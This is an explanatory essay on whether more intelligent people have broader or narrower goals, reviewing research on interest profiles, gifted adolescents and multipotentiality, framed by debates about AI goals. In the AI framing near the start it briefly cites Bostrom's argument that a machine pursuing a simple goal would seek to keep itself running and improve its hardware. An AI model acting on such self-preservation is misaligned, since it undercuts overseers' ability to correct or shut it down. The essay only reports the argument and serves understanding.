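# Does greater human intelligence go with broader or narrower goals?

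## What counts as a broad or a narrow goal

Psychologists have measured how well people reason for over a century, and what people like to do for most of that time. Together, these measurements raise the question of whether more intelligent people pursue more kinds of aims than others, or fewer. The answer is of practical interest to career counsellors and, more recently, to people who argue about the future of artificial intelligence (AI). Some writers expect very capable AI to settle on one simple objective, and they point to intelligent people who have reduced their whole ethics to a single principle, such as maximising pleasure. Others expect capable AI to fail erratically, without serving any one goal. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) compares the failures of today's AI models with those of humans, who are often "a hot mess" too.

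Whether the evidence about people supports either expectation depends on what it measures. Most of it concerns interests, hobbies and careers, and a person's hobbies are a poor guide to what they ultimately want.

### Ability, interest, value and aim

Cognitive ability, or intelligence, here means what intelligence tests measure in common. These tests might involve defining words, repeating digits backwards, copying a pattern with blocks, or working out the rule behind a series of abstract shapes. Charles Spearman discovered in 1904 that people who do well on one of these tests tend to do well on the others, however different the tasks look. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* (Deary, Cox and Hill, 2021) describes the hierarchy that later researchers found, with particular tests at the bottom, domains such as memory and processing speed in the middle, and a general factor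 called *g* at the top. When people of widely varying ability take a varied set of tests, *g* accounts for about 40% of the differences in their scores. Nobody knows what causes *g*. Researchers estimate it from a whole battery of tests if they can, and otherwise from the total score on one mixed test or from a single test that tracks *g* closely.

All of these tests measure how well a person solves assigned problems, not which problems the person would have chosen.

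Being interested in something is different from being good at it. Counsellors call ability the "can do" and interest the "will do", and Lubinski (2010), in *Neglected Aspects and Truncated Appraisals in Vocational Counseling*, points out that people can do plenty of things that do not interest them and can be interested in things they cannot do. One example is the psychologist John Holland, who devised the most widely used scheme for describing interests. According to *John L. Holland*, a biographical chapter from PAR, which publishes his career questionnaire, he took piano lessons from the age of 12 to 22 and considered a career in music. He gave up the idea after noticing that at every recital some small child outplayed everyone else. His doubts were about his ability, and he stayed interested in music. He bought a grand piano with early royalties from the questionnaire, went back to lessons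 in retirement and added singing in 1993.

Interests and abilities affect each other. *Interest–Ability Profiles* (Hyland, Hoff and Rounds, 2022) draws on a theory in which interest leads someone to attempt a task, ability determines the odds of success, and repeated success or failure then raises or lowers the interest. But two students who are equally good at picturing objects in space can end up in different careers if one prefers working with people and the other with things.

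A value is more general than an interest. Interests attach to particular tasks and activities, while *Unifying work values* describes values as overarching guiding principles. In 1969 Holland, then a vice-president at a testing organisation, walked out of a meeting in protest at a management decision and lost his job. He later explained that his employers had been more business-minded than he was, and that he had cared more about developing knowledge. Putting knowledge ahead of business is a value. It can guide a person in research, in teaching or in a dispute with an employer, and it is never completed. *Personal Values in Relation to Risk Intelligence* compares a value to a compass direction and a goal to the coordinates of a place.

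An instrumental aim is something a person wants because it serves another aim, and a final aim is something they want for its own sake. Holland wanted a questionnaire that people could score themselves, at least in part because answer sheets, postage and scoring delays kept people from getting career advice quickly, so self-scoring was an instrumental aim. His final aim may have been to help people, or to have the satisfaction of seeing whether he could build such a questionnaire, which was another motive he gave. He wrote that his memories of his motivation varied from year to year.

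His woodwork has the same ambiguity. *Orthogonality*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, uses carpentry as an example. One person learns it to get a table, and a neighbour learns it because it is pleasant. An observer who saw only their workshops could not tell which was which. Yet the arguments about AI mostly concern final goals. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argues that almost any level of intelligence can in principle go with almost any final goal. This claim, his orthogonality thesis, covers only final goals. A finding about hobbies is relevant to final goals only with a further argument about what the hobbies are for.

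### Four meanings of "narrow"

Breadth means how many distinct kinds of thing a person pursues or wants, and how evenly they divide their attention among them. Someone with six pastimes who gives nearly every free hour to one of them is narrower than the count suggests. "Narrow" can therefore mean having few aims, but people also call someone narrow, or single-minded, for keeping to one aim over a long time. In discussions of AI, the word can also refer to coherence, which is how well behaviour fits the pursuit of one consistent set of goals, however many goals the set contains. It can also refer to simplicity, which means that a short description fully specifies the goal.

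These are easy to confuse, but a person can have one without another. Someone who lives for chess at twenty, sailing at thirty and Sanskrit at forty has one consuming aim at a time, but none that lasts. A neighbour who has kept up a garden, a choir and a chess club for forty years has several lasting aims. Holland resembles the neighbour. He worked on career inventories from 1953 into the 1990s while also making furniture, collecting art and gathering wood from around the world.

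Counting a person's activities can make their goals look broader or narrower than they are. A candidate for mayor may play golf, sing in a choir, keep bees and learn Polish only because voters do. All four hobbies then serve the single goal of winning, and the candidate would drop them if there were no election. Another person might have the same four hobbies and love each for its own sake.

A person can pursue several aims coherently. A parent might divide the week between a job, two children and a cello, and settle conflicts between them the same way each time. Someone with only one aim can still act incoherently, as when a novelist who wants only to finish her book deletes every night what she wrote that morning.

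Hägele and colleagues put a number on one part of this for AI models. They typically give a model the same task at least thirty times and split its error into two parts, bias and variance:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of the error that stays the same from one attempt to the next, and variance is the part that changes. Their measure, error-incoherence, is variance as a share of total error, so it runs from 0 to 1. A model scores 0 if it gives the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question every time, and higher if its answers vary. The measure does not count goals, so a system with twenty goals would score 0 if it made the same mistake on every attempt, and so would a system with no goals.

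The breadth of a goal is also different from the length of its description. An architect whose one aim is to return a bombed palace to its exact state in 1939 would need a book of drawings, inventories and paint recipes to state that aim in full. "Win a medal in every Olympic sport" is seven words long and covers dozens of separate aims. Bostrom's examples of simple final goals for a machine include counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and calculating the digits of pi for ever. Even these need not produce a small range of behaviour, because a machine calculating pi would have reason to adopt the instrumental aims of looking after its power supply, improving its hardware and keeping itself running.

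The length of a goal's description also depends on what the reader already knows. Someone who grew up in a kosher kitchen needs only the four words "Keep a kosher kitchen", while anyone else would need a long manual. Many goals that sound short in English rely on human background knowledge, so anyone who calls a goal simple has to say for whom it is simple.

The human evidence covers these four meanings very unevenly. Interest questionnaires show how many kinds of thing a person likes. Studies of persistence show how long people stay with an aim, and experiments on choice test coherence. Psychologists have no standard test for how long a description of a person's goals would need to be, yet the prediction that capable AI will want something simple relies on that meaning.

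### Six themes and the shape of a profile

Interest researchers mostly use Holland's scheme, which sorts interests into six themes and often goes by their initials, RIASEC:

- **Realistic:** using tools and machines to make concrete things.
- **Investigative:** working on complex problems by means of science.
- **Artistic:** unstructured, creative activity, such as music, writing or theatre.
- **Social:** teaching, helping and caring for people.
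- **Enterprising:** persuading and leading.
- **Conventional:** orderly work with records and data.

A person's scores on the six interest types make up an interest profile, which two numbers, elevation and differentiation, summarise for most purposes. *Concepts and Coefficients Based on John L. Holland's Theory of Vocational Choice* (Hartmann, Heine and Ertl, 2021) sets out the ways of calculating them. Elevation is the average of the scores (some researchers use the sum) and shows how much interest the person has overall. Differentiation is how far apart the scores are, and a profile with little of it is called flat. The traditional measure of differentiation is the highest score minus the lowest. An alternative is the standard deviation, which uses all six scores and measures their typical distance from the average.

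| Scores (R, I, A, S, E, C) | Elevation | Highest minus lowest | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 55, 55, 55, 55, 55, 55 | 55 | 0 | 0 |
| 75, 65, 55, 50, 45, 40 | 55 | 35 | 11.9 |
| 35, 35, 35, 35, 35, 35 | 35 | 0 | 0 |

The people in the top two rows have the same total amount of interest, but one spreads it evenly and the other has a clear favourite and a clear dislike. Differentiation alone does not distinguish the person who likes everything fairly well from the person in the bottom row, who likes nothing much. In *A clarification of Holland's construct of differentiation*, Swanson and Hansen (1986) divided students with flat profiles by the height of their top score. Those with high profiles had better average grades and were more likely to stay in college than those with low ones. Grades are not a test of cognitive ability, but the result is reason enough to distrust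 any study that reports flatness without elevation.

Holland's own scores, from 1990, were 26, 27, 29, 26, 29 and 8, on a scale not comparable with the one in the table. PAR describes the profile as elevated and undifferentiated, since five of the six scores lie within 3 points of one another and counsellors may treat gaps of under 8 points on this questionnaire as trivial. But the traditional formula gives 21, because it counts only the gap between his highest score, 29, and his lowest, the 8 for Conventional work. The formula is a poor guide here, since a man who likes five kinds of work about equally and avoids only the sixth surely has broad interests.

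Elevation and range don't measure how different a person's interests are from each other. Holland arranged the six themes around a hexagon in the order of their initials (RIASEC), so that neighbours resemble each other and opposites have least in common. Investigative is next to Realistic and opposite Enterprising. Suppose two people each score 70 on two themes and 40 on the other four, so both have an elevation of 50 and a range of 30. If one likes Realistic and Investigative work and the other likes Investigative and Enterprising work, the second person's interests are more varied.

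*Similarity of vocational interest profiles within families* (Etzel, Lüdtke and colleagues, 2018) takes the hexagon into account by fitting a wave to the six scores. The wave's average height is the elevation, its amplitude is the differentiation, and the position of its peak shows which activities the person prefers. The amplitude is about 17 for the first imaginary person and exactly 0 for the second, because interests on opposite sides of the hexagon cancel out. This measure therefore gives the person with two strong and very different interests the same score as someone with no preferences at all.

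All these measures sort interests into at most six kinds, so someone devoted to astronomy, genetics and chess problems may score high on Investigative and little else.

### How to read a correlation

Studies of ability and interests usually report a correlation coefficient, *r*, which runs from −1 to +1. At +1, scores on the two measures rise together in a perfect straight line. At −1, one falls in a perfect straight line as the other rises, and at 0 there is no straight-line relation. Squaring *r* gives the share of variance the two measures have in common, where variance is the average squared distance of scores from their mean. A correlation of .30 squares to .09, so ability would account for about 9% of the variance in an interest.

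An IQ of 115 is one standard deviation above the average of 100. If IQ correlated at .30 with scores on an interest scale whose standard deviation was 10, people with an IQ of 115 would score on average 3 points above the mean for that interest. Of two people picked at random, the one with the higher IQ would have the stronger interest about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if IQ and interest were unrelated.

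A small correlation can still matter across a population. Deary and colleagues put the correlation between childhood test scores and later mortality at about .15 to .2, or 2 to 4% of variance. An advantage of 15 IQ points in youth goes with about a 20 to 25% lower risk of death or serious illness over the following decades. An insurer could use that figure, but it would hardly help predict how long a particular child will live.

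A correlation between ability and a single theme is also weak evidence about breadth. Suppose ability correlated at .30 with Investigative interest and at 0 with the other five themes. On scales with a standard deviation of 10, an extra 15 IQ points would go with an average rise of 3 points in the Investigative score, and so of half a point in elevation, the mean of all six scores. The profile would become more differentiated, or peaked, if Investigative was already the person's favourite theme, and flatter if it was the least liked.

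## Interests and values across the range of ability

People who score high on intelligence tests like somewhat different things from people who score low, and psychologists have measured these differences many times. Much of the evidence on whether high scorers also like more things has to come from studies designed for other purposes.

### Which interests go with ability

Ackerman and Heggestad (1997), in *Intelligence, Personality, and Interests*, had only five studies that correlated occupational interests with tested ability, so they described the pattern in words instead of pooling the figures. Realistic interests tended to go with spatial, mathematical and mechanical ability, and Investigative interests with spatial, mathematical and verbal ability. Social and Enterprising interests were either unrelated or negatively related to test scores.

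*Interests and intelligence* (Pässler, Beinicke and Hell, 2015) is a meta-analysis of 27 studies with 55,297 people. Its results for general intelligence come from 11 to 13 samples per interest theme, or about 14,000 people. The table gives the paper's correlations, already corrected for the unreliability of the tests, and the average interest scores they imply for people with IQs of 130 and 70, on scales with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10.

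| Theme | Correlation with general intelligence | Average score at IQ 130 | Average score at IQ 70 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Investigative | .28 | 55.6 | 44.4 |
| Realistic | .23 | 54.6 | 45.4 |
| Conventional | .01 | 50.2 | 49.8 |
| Artistic | −.03 | 49.4 | 50.6 |
| Enterprising | −.08 | 48.4 | 51.6 |
| Social | −.19 | 46.2 | 53.8 |

The last two columns are mirror images. The gap between the highest and lowest score is 9.4 points in both, so the average profile is as differentiated at IQ 70 as at IQ 130, though at IQ 70 it leans towards people instead of science and machines. Elevation hardly changes either, rising from 49.3 at IQ 70 to 50.7 at IQ 130, about a seventh of a standard deviation across 60 IQ points. These correlations show the direction in which interests shift as ability rises, and a profile can shift a long way without becoming broader or narrower.

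A group's average profile is also a poor guide to its members' profiles. If half the group love engines and dislike nursing, and the other half have the opposite preferences, the average is flat even though nobody in the group has a flat profile.

Some interests correlate more strongly with particular abilities than with general intelligence. Artistic interest is almost unrelated to general intelligence, but Pässler and colleagues found that it correlates at .22 with verbal ability and at −.18 with numerical ability, and the two roughly cancel. Some correlations are also stronger in older samples. The correlation between numerical ability and Realistic interest was .22 in samples with an average age under 20 and .47 in older ones, though these figures come from only two and three samples respectively. People may gradually become more interested in what they are good at, but this would leave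 them with fewer interests only if they also dropped the ones that did not match their abilities.

The links also do not hold for every generation. Among men, Pässler and colleagues found a positive correlation between general intelligence and Realistic interest in younger birth cohorts and a negative one in older cohorts. The older pattern appears in Project Talent, which tested about 400,000 American high-school students in 1960. In *Cognitive abilities, personality and interests*, Major (2013) used its data on final-year students and found that boys' general intelligence correlated at −.26 with interest in trades such as riveting and bricklaying, and at +.25 with interest in science. A questionnaire built from job titles measures how people see those jobs as well as which activities they enjoy, and a bright boy in 1960 might have liked working with metal but not wanted to be a riveter.

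### Whether more able people like more kinds of thing

Rost and Hoberg (1998), in *Are gifted teenagers "different" in their interests?*, tested breadth directly. They compared 444 German-speaking pupils in grades 8 and 9: 107 gifted teenagers, 107 of average intelligence, 118 high achievers and 112 average achievers. They measured how intense and how diverse the pupils' interests were, and whether the pupils pursued them by taking things in, reproducing them or creating something new. The groups differed only slightly in intensity, with no consistent pattern, and did not differ significantly in diversity. Boys' and girls' interests differed greatly in all four groups.

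This is the most direct evidence here against a large effect of ability on breadth, but it can't exclude a small one. With 107 pupils in each group, a study has at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is 0.38 standard deviations or more. If diversity of interests correlated with intelligence at .12, and the gifted group had an average IQ of 135, the gifted pupils would score about 0.28 standard deviations higher on diversity, and the chance of a significant result would be only slightly above 50%. A negative correlation of the same size would be just as easy to miss.

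Counting the interest scales on which gifted pupils score higher than other pupils would not settle whether their interests are broader. Suppose they scored higher on 5 of 23 scales, lower on 1 and no differently on the other 17. That would suggest slightly broader interests, but the same result could occur if their interests were just as broad but different, and the questionnaire had more scales for the subjects they prefer.

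Elevation offers another approach, because its correlation with ability follows from figures that researchers already publish. With standardised scales, it needs only the correlation between ability and each interest, and the correlations among the interests:

r(ability, elevation) = (sum of ability's correlations with the *k* interests) ÷ √(*k* + 2 × sum of the correlations between the interests)

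In the Project Talent data reported by Hyland and colleagues, the correlations between mathematical ability and the six themes add up to .47, and the fifteen correlations between the themes add up to 2.72. The denominator is therefore √(6 + 2 × 2.72), or 3.38, and the correlation between mathematical ability and elevation is .47/3.38, or .14. The same calculation works for Major's figures, which cover more interests, and for a much more recent sample of 4,457 German sixth-graders in Ehrtmann, Wolter and Hannover (2019), *The Interrelatedness of Gender-Stereotypical Interest Profiles and Students' Gender-Role Orientation*.

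| Pupils | Ability | Interests | Correlation with elevation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US high-school students, 1960 | Spatial | Six themes | .06 |
| US high-school students, 1960 | Verbal | Six themes | .11 |
| US high-school students, 1960 | Mathematical | Six themes | .14 |
| US final-year boys, 1960 | General | Ten job areas | .11 |
| US final-year girls, 1960 | General | Nine job areas | .21 |
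| German sixth-graders | Reasoning | Six themes | .06 |

All six correlations are positive but small. At .12, the more able of two randomly chosen pupils would have the higher overall level of interest about 54% of the time. At .21, the figure would be 57%. The first five rows come from the same survey, so the six results are not independent.

The highest figure is probably due partly to the choice of jobs in the survey. Major points out that general intelligence correlated positively with most of the interests, and negatively only with non-professional or semi-skilled work, namely clerical jobs for both sexes and trades for boys. Most of the other areas were fields like politics, science, medicine, teaching and architecture, so anyone who wanted a professional job would tend to get a high total. If the survey had divided the trades into five areas and grouped the professions into two, the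 boys' correlation could easily have been negative, even with no change in their tastes.

Differentiation is harder to study because published tables of correlations don't show how far apart each person's own scores are. Researchers can instead use latent profile analysis, which sorts people into groups with similar patterns of scores, and then see which groups the more able people fall into.

Ehrtmann and colleagues did this with the six themes plus interest in mathematics and in German, and found four groups of children. About 17% had low interest in everything, 22% had high interest in everything, 24% preferred stereotypically male subjects, and 37% preferred stereotypically female ones. The researchers wrongly expected good reasoners to be over-represented in the group that liked everything. A child one standard deviation better at reasoning had about 15% higher odds of being in the all-high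 group rather than the all-low group, but about 30% higher odds of being in the male-typed group rather than the all-high one. Reasoning did not predict whether a child was in the all-high or the female-typed group.

Better reasoners were less likely to have no particular interests, but no more likely to be interested in everything. The reasoning test had only 12 items, all pattern puzzles, and each vocational theme had just three questions. Ehrtmann and colleagues suggest that this kind of reasoning test may favour children who like mathematics and science.

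A study of intelligence and vocational interests in Taipei also found the clearest difference at the lower end of the range. For *國民中小學學生智力水準與職業興趣之相關研究*, 洪 (1981) gave 480 fifth- and eighth-graders a Chinese questionnaire based on Holland's themes. Pupils with intellectual disabilities reported far fewer interests of every type than the other pupils. Their answers also followed a single dimension, as if they had liked or disliked jobs in general, while the interests of bright and average pupils had a similar, more complex structure. Bright pupils differed from average ones only in their stronger Investigative and Artistic interests. 洪 suggests that the pupils with disabilities might not have known enough about the jobs. If so, the gap may reflect a lack of information as much as a lack of interest.

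Together with Rost and Hoberg's result, this would fit a curve that rises at low levels of ability and is flat from the average upwards. The Project Talent data don't fit it. Hyland and colleagues sorted the American students into eight groups using three abilities and the six themes. Two of the groups had flat profiles. One, with 10% of the students, had average ability and below-average interest in everything. The other, with 9%, had low ability and above-average interest in everything, the opposite of the Taipei result. The group with the highest abilities, another 10%, had a clear peak in Investigative interests rather than liking everything.

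The low-ability group with so many interests has at least two possible explanations. These students may really have been open to any sort of work, perhaps because no school subject had yet stood out as a strength. Or they may have tended to tick "like" for every job, which would raise all their scores whatever their tastes. Elevation can't distinguish between these explanations. Sex also complicates the comparison, because 99% of this group were boys and nearly 98% of the flat group with average ability were girls.

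Hyland and colleagues also had knowledge scores in 14 areas, from physics to theatre and the Bible. Students in the most able group knew more than average about all 14, and slightly more about literature than the "cultural" group, whose strongest interests were Artistic and Social. High ability evidently lets people learn a good deal about subjects they aren't especially drawn to. Anyone who judged the range of a clever person's interests by conversation would therefore tend to overestimate it.

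### Flat profiles in gifted girls

Vock, Köller and Nagy (2013), in *Vocational interests of intellectually gifted and highly achieving young adults*, surveyed 4,694 German students, about 19 years old, in their last year of school. The gifted students had stronger Investigative and Realistic interests than the others and weaker Social ones. Pässler and colleagues included this sample in their pooled data, so it does not independently confirm their result. Among the gifted students, the boys had pronounced Realistic and Investigative interests and low Social ones, but the girls had a flat profile.

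It may be possible to explain the girls' result without multipotentiality, the idea that gifted people are often equally able and equally interested in many fields, although the result looks like support for it. Ehrtmann and colleagues' sixth-graders rated their interests from 1 to 5. Girls averaged 2.54 for Realistic interest and 3.67 for Social interest, while boys averaged 3.42 and 3.15. If higher ability goes with more Realistic interest and less Social interest in both sexes, as it does in the meta-analysis, girls' profiles would become flatter with ability because their lower score rises and their higher score falls. Boys' profiles would become more peaked because Realistic interest is already their higher score.

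The same shift can therefore produce a flat profile in one sex and a pronounced one in the other, even if ability doesn't affect breadth itself. Vock and colleagues' students were seven or eight years older than Ehrtmann's, but the usual sex differences in Realistic and Social interests are large in adults too.

The flat profile is an average across gifted girls, so it doesn't show whether individual girls have broad interests. Each girl might like all six themes about equally, or the group might be made up of specialists, with some devoted to physics, others to painting and others to medicine.

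### Openness and curiosity

Ability could also go with wider interests indirectly, through personality. Openness to experience, one of the five traits in the most widely used model of personality, describes people's enjoyment of ideas, art and unfamiliar things. Personality generally has little to do with general cognitive ability, but openness is the main exception. *Relationship among Traits Relevant to Readiness*, a review by the American testing organisation ACT, reports that meta-analyses have found correlations between openness and interests of .24 to .48 for Artistic, .21 to .42 for Investigative and .12 to .31 for Social. ACT interprets these correlations as a sign of "generalized interest" because they cover half of Holland's themes.

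A plausible mechanism is that success increases interest, as in the theory Hyland and colleagues draw on. If so, a curious child who learns quickly should stay interested in more of the things she tries. Psychologists call traits like curiosity investment traits, because they affect how much of their ability people put into learning. They include need for cognition (the enjoyment of effortful thinking) and typical intellectual engagement (the usual appetite for intellectual activity). Pässler and colleagues cite research linking both to greater knowledge and better academic performance.

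Openness is a weak explanation for the link between ability and interests, however. *The Enriching Interplay between Openness and Interest* cites a meta-analysis by Mount and colleagues in which openness correlated .42 with Artistic interest and .25 with Investigative interest. Suppose openness correlated .30 with ability. If ability affected interests only through openness, it would correlate about .13 (.30 × .42) with Artistic interest and about .08 with Investigative interest. Pässler and colleagues found correlations of −.03 and .28 for general intelligence. Openness therefore leaves most of the link with Investigative interest unexplained, and it implies a link with Artistic interest that Pässler and colleagues did not find.

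Part of the trouble is that openness has at least two components. *The Enriching Interplay* describes work by Sullivan and Hansen in which a liking for beauty largely accounted for openness's link with Artistic interests, while the more intellectual side of openness was related to Investigative interests. A person can be high in either component without the other. Someone who reads everything about mathematics and never visits a gallery may well get a respectable openness score, which would not be evidence of wide interests.

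ACT notes that openness is more closely related to crystallised intelligence, which is what people have learned, than to fluid intelligence, which is how well they reason about new problems. In *Personality and Intelligence*, a study of working adults, investment-related traits went with higher ability scores overall. After controlling for general ability, the personality traits had positive links with verbal tests and negative links with quantitative and spatial tests. These results fit the explanation that curiosity makes people knowledgeable, and a large vocabulary then raises their test scores. If that is right, wide interests would be a cause of high scores at least as much as a result of them, and making someone better at reasoning would not necessarily make them curious about more things.

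### Values and life goals

Values are closer to final aims than interests are. A person may want to be a chemist for the salary, but someone who values knowledge may want it for its own sake. Holland expected each of his types to have characteristic values and life goals as well as interests. Since intelligence is linked to Investigative interests, there is some reason to expect able people to value understanding.

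Hyland and colleagues review evidence that points this way, though it concerns people's relative strengths, not their overall level of ability. People whose verbal ability is stronger than their other abilities are more likely to have aesthetic values, meaning that they care most about form and beauty. People who are strongest in mathematical or spatial ability are more likely to have theoretical values, meaning that they care most about discovering what is true. A novelist and a physicist with the same IQ might well differ in this way, but that wouldn't imply that either has more values than the other.

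The terms are familiar from the *Study of Values*, a questionnaire by the psychologists Gordon Allport and Philip Vernon that first appeared in 1931. Its other four values are economic, social, political and religious. People taking it have to choose between values, and everyone has the same total number of points to spread over the six, so a high score on one value means lower scores on others. Everyone therefore has the same elevation. Two people who care equally about all six values would get identical results, even if one cares passionately and the other only faintly. The test can still show that one person's values are more lopsided than another's, and comparing lopsidedness across the range of ability would provide useful evidence on breadth. Correlations between ability and single values don't provide such evidence, for the same reason that correlations with single interests don't.

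Ehrtmann and colleagues' survey included four statements about gender roles, such as one about whether girls should be able to learn the same professions as boys. Children who reasoned better gave more egalitarian answers, with a correlation of .11, or about 1% of the variance. If this reflects a difference in values, it is a difference in what the children value, not in how many things they value.

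Life goals present the same difficulty. Ehrtmann and colleagues mention a study in which general cognitive ability predicted higher occupational aspirations, but "higher" refers to the job's status. A pupil who hopes to become a surgeon has one career in mind, as does a pupil who hopes to become a hospital porter. The future surgeon will need more instrumental aims, beginning with good marks in chemistry, and may pursue some of them enthusiastically. That enthusiasm would count as a liking for science on an interest questionnaire, whether or not it lasted beyond the application to medical school.

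A person with many interests can have fewer values than a person with one. A retired engineer might study geology, Latin and chess openings only because she loves working out how things fit together. Her brother studies nothing but astronomy, but he does it for three reasons: he loves the beauty of the sky, wants to find out what is true about it, and wants a comet named after him. On a questionnaire about activities, she would score as the broader of the two. To count their final aims, a researcher would have to ask each of them what they would give up if it stopped leading to anything else. Finding out whether that count varies with intelligence would mean asking the same question of people of very different ability.

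## Whether gifted adolescents have many equal interests

School counsellors have long claimed that many gifted teenagers are multipotential, meaning that they are so good at everything, and so equally interested in it all, that they struggle to settle on a career. The Duke Gifted Letter, which advises parents of gifted children, explains some teenagers' indecision at the end of high school this way.

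Rost and Hoberg found that gifted and average pupils have similarly diverse interests, but this doesn't fully refute the claim. A sizeable minority of gifted pupils could like everything without raising the gifted group's average, if other gifted pupils had unusually narrow interests. To find such a minority, researchers have to look at each pupil's interests individually.

### Why easy tests make abilities look equal

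Suppose a thirteen-year-old scores 99% in maths and 98% in English on tests written for her age. She may be able to follow the maths lessons of an eighteen-year-old and the English lessons of a fourteen-year-old, but neither test has questions hard enough to show this difference. Psychologists call this a ceiling effect. It makes gifted children's ability profiles look flat even when their abilities differ.

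Above-level testing gives children a test meant for much older pupils, which raises the ceiling on scores. The main source of such data is the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY), which began in 1971 and has over 5,000 participants, according to Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt Peabody scholars awarded prestigious Dunnette Prize* (2026). Most took the SAT, an American college entrance exam, at 12 or 13. Its mathematical and verbal sections are each scored from 200 to 800.

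Achter, Lubinski and colleagues (1999), in *Assessing Vocational Preferences Among Gifted Adolescents Adds Incremental Validity to Abilities*, report the SAT scores of 432 participants from the first three cohorts. Boys averaged 591 in maths and 445 in verbal, and girls averaged 526 and 461. Nearly all of these children would have scored close to full marks in both subjects on an ordinary school test. Lubinski and Benbow (2021), in *Intellectual Precocity*, point out that even the SAT would have been too easy for them by 17 or 18, the age it was designed for.

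### The test of multipotentiality

Achter, Lubinski and Benbow (1996), in *Multipotentiality Among the Intellectually Gifted*, looked for pupils who fit the counsellors' description of multipotentiality among more than 1,000 SMPY participants. They used the participants' scores on above-level ability tests, an interest questionnaire and the *Study of Values*. They counted a profile as flat if its scores were close together, whether high or low. A pupil fit the multipotential pattern only if their profiles for abilities, interests and values were all flat.

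In Cohort 4, 57.9% of the pupils had flat ability profiles, 28.2% had flat interests and 23.1% had flat values. Thirteen of 273 pupils, or 4.8%, had flat profiles in all three. The claim that fewer than 5% of gifted adolescents are multipotential comes from this last figure.

Most of that low figure comes from requiring three things together. If flatness in one area had nothing to do with flatness in the others, the expected share would be

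0.579 × 0.282 × 0.231 = 0.038

or 3.8%, which is about 10 pupils instead of the 13 who turned up. An equally strict definition would make specialists look uncommon too. If the three kinds of profile were unrelated, only about 23% of the cohort would have had a pronounced profile in all three areas. At least 57.9% had a flat profile of some kind, and an author who wanted to defend the counsellors could have put that in the abstract.

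The useful figure for breadth is the 28.2% with flat interests, because someone who likes physics, theatre and nursing equally has broad interests even if she is much better at physics.

Even that figure is hard to interpret, because the frequency of flat profiles depends on the cutoff and the number of scores in a profile. The table gives the share of people whose scores would all lie within one or two standard deviations of each other if scores were normally distributed. The correlation for six interests is the average among Holland's themes in Project Talent, and the correlation for abilities is only illustrative.

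| Scores in the profile | Correlation between scores | All within 1 standard deviation | All within 2 standard deviations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two abilities | .50 | 68% | 95% |
| Three abilities | .50 | 42% | 89% |
| Six interests | .18 | 3% | 38% |

These calculations are for the general population, not a gifted one. With six interest scores, flat profiles are rare at a cutoff of one standard deviation, but at a cutoff of two standard deviations, more than a third of people have them. Two ability scores will usually look flat at either cutoff. So although twice as many of Cohort 4's pupils had flat ability profiles as flat interest profiles, their abilities were not necessarily more even than their interests.

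The table also bears on Lubinski and Benbow's stronger claim that multipotentiality "evaporates when assessments cover the full range of all three primary abilities", meaning mathematical, verbal and spatial. Measuring a third ability will reduce the number of flat profiles in any population, because more pairs of scores can differ. In 1996, most of Cohort 4 still had flat ability profiles even with above-level testing, so "shrinks" would be fairer than "evaporates". The 1996 paper remains the only work on multipotentiality in the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth's *Principal Publications on Key Topics*, a list that runs to 2025.

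### Differences within the top 1%

Flat interests were almost exactly as common in SMPY's Cohort 3, whose members had extreme ability, as in Cohort 4, whose members had very high ability. The children in Cohort 3 had scored at least 700 in maths or at least 630 in verbal before they were 13, which puts them at about the top 1 in 10,000 for their age. Of these children, 28.8% had flat interests, but only 9.9% had flat values.

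The high proportion of boys in Cohort 3 may explain part of the difference in values. Of the 75 Cohort 3 members in the 1999 analysis, 60 were boys. Achter and colleagues found that gifted boys tended to put theoretical values, the concern with discovering what is true, well above the rest, while girls' values were more balanced. Boys also tend to have more distinct interests, so the surplus of boys should have made flat interests rarer in Cohort 3 as well, but it didn't.

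Flat ability profiles were also rarer in Cohort 3, partly because one extreme score was enough to get in. Suppose mathematical and verbal ability correlate at .50. A child who is 3.7 standard deviations above average in maths (roughly 1 in 10,000) will on average be about 1.9 above average in verbal ability. That is still in the top 3%, but nearly two standard deviations below the child's maths ability. Admitting children on their combined score would have let in more all-rounders. The imbalances in Cohort 3 are real, but their frequency isn't evidence that abilities generally become more uneven towards the top.

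Restricted range is a further problem with comparisons among gifted people. The top 1% begins at an IQ of about 135, and most people in it score only slightly higher. If IQs follow a normal distribution, their standard deviation within this group is only about 4.7 points, compared with 15 in the whole population. A correlation shrinks when one of the variables hardly varies. Pässler and colleagues found a correlation of .28 between intelligence and Investigative interest in their meta-analysis, which would fall to about .09 in a random sample of the top 1%. A correlation of .12 between intelligence and overall level of interest would fall to about .04, and a study would need more than 5,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

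Lubinski and Benbow stress that the top 1% contains more than a third of the whole range of ability. This fits with the small standard deviation, because the range depends on the few people at the far end. SMPY deliberately recruited many of them. About one in eight members of its first three cohorts are in Cohort 3, whereas only about one in a hundred people in the top 1% in maths are at that level. The similar rates of flat interests in Cohorts 3 and 4 are therefore better evidence than most gifted samples could provide, and they make it unlikely that interests broaden or narrow sharply over this part of the range.

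### What the 1996 test leaves open

Achter, Lubinski and Benbow had no comparison group of average ability. Gifted teenagers' interests would be unusually broad if 15% of average teenagers had flat interests by the same criterion, and unusually narrow if 40% did. The SMPY figures provide no evidence for either possibility. Hyland and colleagues classed about 19% of ordinary pupils as having flat interests, and Ehrtmann and colleagues about 39%. The gifted figure falls between these, but both teams grouped pupils by statistical similarity instead of using a cutoff, so the comparison is very weak evidence.

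The values test makes people choose between values, so it may exaggerate small preferences. A girl who cares only slightly more about truth than about beauty can choose truth whenever the two compete, and end up with a profile like that of someone who hardly notices beauty. The Duke newsletter recommends career questionnaires that allow only one answer per question, because they pinpoint a child's interests, but they would do so even for a child who really did like everything.

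Counting flat profiles without regard to the height of the scores probably overstated how many pupils fit the counsellors' claim. A multipotential pupil is supposed to have strong interests in many fields, but an unknown share of the 28.2% with flat profiles presumably had little interest in any. But a pupil can also have broad interests without a flat profile, as Holland did by the traditional formula.

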